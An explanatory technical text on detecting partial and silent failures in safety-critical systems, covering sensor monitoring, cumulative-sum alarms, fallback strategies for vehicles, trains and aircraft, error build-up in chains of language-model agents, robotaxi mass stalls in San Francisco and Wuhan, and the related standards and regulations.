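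Crashes are at least two to three times as common as silent corruption at Meta, whose data centres supplied the figures on real chips. To find the silent cases, Meta runs calculations designed to expose defects:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it tests a machine | While the machine is out of service | During normal work |
| Length of a test | Minutes | Milliseconds |
| Time between rounds | About 60 days | About 7 days |
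| Defects detected | About 93% | About 77% |

The percentages can't include defects that nobody has found, so the true shares may be lower. A processor that becomes defective just after a Fleetscanner test can corrupt data for nearly two months before the next test.

Turco and colleagues' method, DOC, tests an image network while it is running. It combines the check on a layer's sums described earlier with known-answer tests, which use stored images that the network classifies by a narrow margin. The check on the sums caught nearly all the wrong answers but only 17% of the faults that could cause one, because the faults it caught each spoil many answers, while the others spoil only a few. Adding five test images raised the share of faults detected to 87%, and 21 images raised it to 92.5%. The researchers chose the images one at a time, each time picking the one that exposed the most faults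 not yet covered.

About 5.5% of ordinary inputs trigger the tests, so each test image adds about 5.5% to the average computation. Five images add 28%, and 21 add 116%. If the network needs 40 ms per image, a full round of 21 also delays the answer by 0.84 seconds. Five images therefore seem better unless the faults they miss are very dangerous. These results come from a small classifier and may not hold for a large pedestrian detector.

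### Partial failures in a learned component

Gray failure in a cloud service is discovered because some user notices it. But a planner usually can't detect that its list of pedestrians is incomplete, so the failure looks like normal operation until the list conflicts with another source.

A camera-based detector can fail in part in several ways:

| Failure | Effect | A measurement that may reveal it |
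|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | The detector finds people later, or misses them | The distance at which it first reports each person |
| A lost class, such as cyclists after a software update | Every other kind of object still appears | Disagreement with other sensors, counted for each class |
| A blind region in the image | Objects vanish when they enter it | Disagreement counted for each part of the image |
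| Slow drift, as when a camera mount bends | Each week resembles the one before | A comparison with records from when the camera was new |

An overall average can hide a partial failure. If a detector normally finds 95% of objects and 2% of objects are cyclists, missing every cyclist lowers the average only to about 93%. A monitor that compares each day with the previous month can miss slow drift. Suppose the detector's disagreement with a radar rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The monthly average lags by about two weeks, so the difference stays at about 0.2 points, even though the disagreement grows by four points in 40 weeks. Comparing each day with a fixed reference avoids this, but engineers have to update the reference when conditions change for harmless reasons, such as a new season.

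Dirt on a camera lens doesn't affect a radar, so comparing camera and radar detections can reveal a car that the camera misses. It can't reveal objects that both sensors miss, and radar is a weak check on pedestrians because they reflect much less of its signal than cars do. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A third sensor may show this, unless heavy spray or snow disturbs two of the three at once.

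Combining the sensors can hide the problem, much as error correction hides a worn disk. If the car's software accepts an object that either sensor reports, the radar fills many of the gaps a dirty camera leaves, and the car drives normally. Huang and colleagues warn that when a system masks failures without detecting them, nobody replaces the failed parts, and eventually too many have failed. The software should therefore record each object that only one sensor reported, even when the combined list is right.

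*Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* proposes using other vehicles in the same way. Cars and roadside sensors would share lists of the objects they detect, and pedestrians and cyclists could send their positions from their phones. Software would combine this information into one model of the scene and compare each car's list with it. If three cars and a roadside camera report a cyclist that a fourth car should detect but doesn't, the fourth car probably has a fault and could switch to a fallback system.

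This is still a concept, which Castelino and colleagues plan to test in simulation. They point out that a monitor in the car would have more information than one in a roadside computer, which would be independent of the car but might react too late. The method can't help on an empty road or with an object that only one car can see. Cars with the same detector may miss the same cyclist. Delays also cause false disagreements, because a car moving at 30 m/s is 9 m from its reported position after 300 ms.

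With only one sensor, software can look for inconsistencies over time. Once a detector reports a person 25 m ahead, the software can estimate where that person was a second earlier and check whether the detector should have found them then. If the average distance at first detection falls from 40 m to 30 m over several weeks, the lens may be getting dirty. This method cannot reveal a person whom the detector never reports.

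Test inputs with known answers can fill part of this gap. Engineers can store pictures of every class, including cyclists, and run the network on them after each software update. These pictures don't pass through the lens, so they can't reveal a dirty camera. A printed target at a known distance in the garage tests the lens too, but only when the car is there. Neither test covers objects unlike the ones it uses.

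### A cumulative-sum test

A single disagreement between sensors is weak evidence, so a monitor has to add up many of them. Suppose a camera and a radar normally disagree in 2% of frames, and dirt on the lens raises this to 6%. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a score that starts at zero. After each frame it adds the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is with a dirty lens than with a clean one:

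- A disagreement adds ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10.
- An agreement adds ln(0.94/0.98), or about −0.042.

If the result is negative, the test resets the score to zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

About 26 agreements cancel one disagreement. With a clean lens there are 49 agreements for every disagreement, so the score keeps returning to zero. With a dirty lens there are only about 16, and the score rises by an average of

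0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 ≈ 0.027 per frame.

With h = 13.8, an alarm takes roughly 13.8/0.027 frames, or about 520 using unrounded values. At 20 frames a second, this is 26 seconds.

The threshold of 13.8 comes from a guarantee that, for a threshold h, false alarms are on average at least e^h frames apart, which here is about a million frames, or 14 hours. The guarantee is cautious, since the actual average is around 50 million frames by a standard approximation, or a month of continuous driving. If one false alarm in a million frames is acceptable, a threshold of about 10 is enough and shortens detection to about 19 seconds.

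Even that is slow compared with a missing message. The timeout in the earlier example detects a crashed detector within 165 ms, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 5 m. In 26 seconds, it travels 780 m. The delay also depends strongly on how bad the failure is. With the threshold at 13.8 and the same scoring, the approximate times are:

| Share of frames with disagreement after the failure | Time to alarm |
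|---|---|
| 3% | More than half an hour |
| 4% | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 6% | 26 seconds |
| 10% | 10 seconds |
| 20% | 4 seconds |
| 100% | 0.65 seconds |

At 3%, the score still tends to fall, so an alarm needs an unusual run of disagreements. A designer can tune the test to catch small changes, but detecting them will still take much longer than 26 seconds.

All these figures assume that frames are independent, which is unrealistic at 20 frames a second. If the camera misses a parked lorry for two seconds, the sensors disagree in 40 frames in a row, and 13 are enough for an alarm. In practice, false alarms would therefore be far more frequent than one in a million frames. The monitor could reduce this problem by using only one frame per second, but 520 observations would then take almost nine minutes. Frames one second apart may not be independent either, so engineers have to set the threshold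 from long recordings of real driving.

The test also assumes that the normal rate stays at 2%. If rain alone raises it to 6%, the alarm will go off even when the lens is clean. Separate normal rates for rain, darkness and different kinds of road would help, but each needs its own recordings.

### Errors that accumulate in language-model agents

Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, may also get worse without any single obvious error. The preprint *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports that information degrades as agents pass it along a chain. In every failure Liu observed, the failing component still reported that it was working. Like a heartbeat signal, such a report shows only that the agent is running.

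Liu measured how much of the data remained consistent after different numbers of hand-overs, or hops. The last column shows what a steady loss of 15% at each hop after the first would give:

| Hops | Consistent data, as reported | With a steady loss of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 85% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 72% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 52% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 23% |

Small losses at each agent can thus ruin most of the data after ten hops. But these numbers don't support Liu's broader claim that disorder in such systems grows exponentially. When each hop loses the same percentage of the data, it destroys less than the hop before, because less remains. Liu's measure of disorder also can't exceed 1, so it can't grow exponentially for long. The paper's text gives the growth rate as 0.0046 per round of interaction, while one of its figures gives 0.040 for unprotected agents. Disorder would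 double in about 150 rounds at the lower rate and about 17 at the higher.

The results also warrant caution because Liu is the paper's only author, works for a company, and promotes a remedy of Liu's own design, which scores 100% in every relay test. In more realistic tests of single tasks, such as file operations, even agents without the remedy always produced correct files, although they scored lower on a broader measure of quality. The preprint is reasonable evidence that errors can build up along a chain of agents, but not that they inevitably do.

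A designer can check for this build-up by comparing the last agent's work with the original instructions. Comparing it with the previous agent's message would show only a small difference at each hop, which is the same problem as with the monitor that compares a drifting camera with last month's average. An ordinary program can check facts that must stay the same, such as an order number or a spending limit, against the original instructions without relying on any agent's own report.

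## What should the system do when an output stops?

A missing output prevents harm only if the receiver can do something safe without it. When a train's on-board computer stops getting radio messages, it can apply the brakes. But if the only computer that controls an aircraft's elevators stops sending commands in flight, the result may be as bad as a wrong command. Designers who make a component stop its output when it fails therefore also have to plan how the receiver will respond.

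### Trains, road vehicles and aircraft

Stopping is usually safe for a train because the signalling system reserves the track ahead. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 63 seconds and 1.4 km to stop. If that stretch lies within the train's movement authority, no other train should be on it, so the last message stays usable for more than a minute. However, a burning train should leave a tunnel before it stops, so many trains let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake.

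Nobody reserves the road ahead of a car. If the car brakes in its lane, the vehicle behind may hit it, and if it stops on a level crossing, a train may hit it. The system has to choose where to stop, and to reach a better place, such as a hard shoulder or a side street, it must keep sensing and steering for some time after the failure. Stolte and colleagues add that other road users may have to adapt to a vehicle that pulls over, so engineers can't judge whether stopping is safe from that vehicle alone.

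An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, which over an ocean can take hours, so the rules for large aircraft require that no single failure can be catastrophic. Designers meet this requirement mainly with redundant equipment, and the last fallback is usually the crew. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections. France's accident investigators found that the speed readings were valid again within about a minute, but by then the pilots had begun to lose control. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot was right to stop acting on unreliable data, but the pilots who took over did not respond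 safely.

### Four responses, from milliseconds to a full stop

When a car's pedestrian detector stops producing output, the planner can at first keep using the last list of pedestrians. Suppose the list shows someone standing 1.5 m from the car's path, with an error of up to 0.2 m. If that person can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the possible error after t seconds is 0.2 + t² metres, which is 0.24 m after 0.2 seconds and 1.2 m after one second. After about 1.1 seconds, the person could be in the car's path. Tracking software commonly handles this by increasing the estimated error at each step without a new measurement, but it can only do this for people it is already tracking. If a child steps out from behind a parked van after the last image, the prediction won't include the child.

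The planner can also switch to another channel, such as a second detector with its own camera and processor. If the second detector is already running, the switch takes one message. If the detector first has to start and load a neural network, the switch may take several seconds. Switching is useless if the second channel has stopped for the same reason as the first, as happened on Ariane 5. The second channel may also be less capable. A car that has to rely on radar alone will detect pedestrians late, so it also has to slow down.

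Reducing speed greatly shortens braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 18.8 m to stop from 15 m/s (54 km/h), but only 4.7 m from half that speed. The car can also give up nonessential functions, such as overtaking or turning across oncoming traffic. Stolte and colleagues compare such degraded operation with the "limp home" mode of a combustion engine, which lets a driver finish a trip slowly.

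If none of this is enough, the car has to reach a safe state, which requires a path to a stopping place. The failed part may be the planner that normally calculates such paths. Stolte and colleagues describe a design from the German research project UNICAR*agil* that prepares for this. Whenever the normal driving software produces a trajectory, it also produces an emergency path with a maximum speed for each part. It sends both to a separate subsystem called Safe Halt, so the car can stop along a path calculated before the planner failed.

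### The time budget

The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Detection and reaction together have to fit within this interval. If the car can't reach a safe state that quickly, it needs an "emergency operation" that keeps the risk acceptable until it does.

For a car, it is easier to budget in metres than in seconds, because the car takes longer to cover each metre as it brakes. Suppose the detector crashes while the car is driving at 15 m/s, and the last picture showed 42.5 m of clear road, the camera's limit in the earlier example.

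| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: from the last picture until the timeout expires | 0.205 s | 3.1 m |
| Decision: the planner chooses a response | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Action: the brakes build up force | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Action: the car brakes at 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 18.8 m |
| Total | 3.1 s | 27.8 m |

This leaves 14.7 m, or about one second at full speed, for the planner to wait for the detector to restart or for a second channel to take over. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the same steps take 45.4 m, so the car would leave the area it had seen to be clear even if it reacted at once. The highest speed at which it can still stop within 42.5 m is about 69 km/h. A designer who wants a higher speed has to shorten one of the steps or use a camera that sees farther. These distances are safe only if the last list was right and nobody has walked into the clear area since.

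### One abstention or a run of them

The system needs a different rule for abstentions than for crashes, because a working detector sometimes abstains. If the detector reports each abstention in its regular message, the car in the example can tolerate 22 in a row, or 1.1 seconds, before it has to start braking.

How often that happens depends on whether abstentions come in groups. Suppose the detector processes 20 pictures a second and abstains on 5% of them. If abstentions were independent, a run of three would begin about every seven minutes, and a run of 22 would practically never occur. But successive pictures are alike, so one abstention makes another more likely. If the chance of another is 80% after each abstention, a run of three begins about every eight seconds and a run of 22 about every nine minutes. A car that made an emergency stop every nine minutes would endanger the traffic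 behind it.

The car can make fewer stops if it slows down early. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it can tolerate 59 abstentions in a row, a run that happens about once in 580 hours on the same assumptions. Slowing down has little downside, so the car can do it after a short run of abstentions and stop only after a long one. The 580-hour figure is still too optimistic, because fog can last for many minutes, and assuming an 80% chance that each abstention is followed by another makes such long runs look almost impossible.

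Engineers also need to record the share of abstentions over days and weeks, because a detector with a dirty lens may abstain on every second picture without ever abstaining twice in a row.

### When both channels abstain

Suppose the car has two detectors that each abstain on 5% of pictures, and the planner can use either. If their abstentions are independent, both abstain on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of pictures. If the abstentions have a correlation ρ, the share is

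p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the abstention rate of each channel. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, more than ten times as much.

| Correlation | Both abstain | Chance that the second abstains when the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 90.5% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second channel is missing in more than half the cases in which the planner needs it.

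A correlation this high doesn't require any connection between the two detectors. Suppose fog is present 4% of the time, and each detector abstains on 80% of pictures in fog and 1.9% in clear weather. Suppose also that their abstentions are independent within each kind of weather. Each detector then abstains on about 5% of all pictures, and both abstain on 2.6%, a correlation of almost 0.5.

Both detectors abstain on 64% of pictures in fog and on less than 0.04% in clear weather, so the average of 2.6% describes neither condition. A test drive on a clear day would therefore make the pair look excellent. In fog, the second detector adds little, and the car has to slow down or stop anyway. Glare has a similar effect on two cameras that face the same way, but much less effect on a camera paired with a laser scanner. Designers gain more from a second channel that abstains in different conditions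 from the first than from one that abstains less often on average.

### San Francisco and Wuhan

A single cause can also make many cars abstain at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go and wait at the junction for the reply. Such a request is a kind of abstention in which a person serves as the second channel.

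The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, adds that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day.

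The cars shared one limited fallback, so a modest rise in requests could have had a large effect. For example, if ten people each needed 30 seconds per request, they could handle 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars would get a prompt reply. At 30 a minute, the backlog would grow by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the next one would wait 15 minutes. The real numbers are unknown. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for its fleet or how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

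*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists some of the consequences. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another fully blocked a street near a working fire, and a third obstructed firefighters at the substation. One public transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports, but it also says it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

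The SFCTA's and Waymo's figures mostly agree. The SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits Waymo's percentage. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so the SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis can't be right and is probably the number of stops.

Some of the cars blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Testing a single car would not reveal this problem.

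Another mass stop happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began to receive calls at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars, Baidu's robotaxis, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more (Reuters, 2026). No one was injured, but some passengers hesitated to get out among moving traffic, according to a fuller version of the report in GDN Online.

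The police blamed a suspected "system failure". Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that after about 30 minutes a recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue". It also quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication breakdown was the most likely cause. Zhu was guessing as an outsider, and Baidu had not explained the cause when these reports appeared. If Zhu is right, each car may have responded to a lost connection as its designers intended. After the outage, China stopped issuing new licences for automated vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

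### Stopping too often and too rarely

Unnecessary stops also injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch investigation based on workplace safety records. Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, caused dozens of injuries to their own test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Contractors at Zoox also said that its software sometimes shut down and made the car stop abruptly. In that case a platform failure stopped the outputs, as a fail-safe design requires, but the car's response to the missing outputs was dangerous.

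The opposite mistake is to keep driving when the car should stop. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after two incidents. According to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report that quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, three driverless cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the repeated entries into zones with workers in them an immediate threat to public safety. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that the company then recalled its cars for a software update and suspended freeway trips nationwide. He doubts that the car behind the police would have hit anyone, but agrees that even a small chance of a collision is unacceptable.

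These cases call for opposite responses, so a single threshold for doubt can't settle them. Chow's rule needs a figure for the loss from one abstention. That loss is close to zero when one taxi waits ten seconds at a junction on a quiet evening. During a blackout, the taxi's request for confirmation joins a long queue, and the car may block an ambulance. A threshold that Waymo chose for normal days therefore led to too many requests on that Saturday. The company gives a similar explanation, saying that it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

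Waymo's remedies are sensible because they provide more information, which is better than simply making the cars less cautious. The company can now mark an area as having a power outage, so that cars request help less often when they detect dark traffic lights there. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. The first remedy depends on somebody marking the right area, and neither helps when many cars request help for the same unanticipated reason. In that situation, the cars need a response that uses no shared resource, such as pulling out of traffic before requesting help.

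### What standards and regulations require

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't complete its trip. At Level 4, the system must reach that state without help from a human driver.

Documents differ on whether this condition counts as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448 equated the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them and required both after a failure. They agree with the technical report. A car that has stopped in a fast lane after a failure may have reduced its risk as far as it could and still be in unacceptable danger.

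UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stays available. After a failure, the system normally asks the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the request, with hazard lights on and braking that should not exceed 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. From 130 km/h, ten seconds of waiting and nine of braking at that limit take 19 seconds and cover more than 500 m. A system that goes silent when it fails can't comply, so enough of it has to be fail-operational for that long.

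Under German law, a driverless car that loses the radio link to its technical supervisor must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which means standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. This makes sense for a single car, but if a mobile network fails across a city, the rule stops every car in a fleet at about the same time. The requirement to stop in the safest possible place should at least keep them out of junctions.

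In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), including UN Regulation No. 185. Such a regulation applies in every country that has joined the underlying agreement, unless the country objects or chooses not to apply it on the date it takes effect (United Nations, 2026). The drafters amended the fallback requirements as late as the final version, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. In November, GRVA (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles, submitted guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide, including for driving after a failure.

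The draft calls the state a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", and manufacturers must report when a car needs to reach one and fails. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, points out that manufacturers don't have to report a car that reaches this condition but stops in an unsafe place, a term the draft doesn't define. Under that wording, a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire engine would comply with the rule.

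San Francisco's agencies want California to deal with this separately. They asked state regulators to require every operator to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size, test it in exercises with the city, and disclose how many times its cars stop, where, and for how long. A state law, AB 1777, already covers how operators communicate with emergency services and keep their cars away from emergency scenes. On 20 December, the city sent two warnings to keep cars away from the fire near Grant Avenue. Twenty-one minutes after the first, a dispatcher was still on hold about the Waymo blocking the street.
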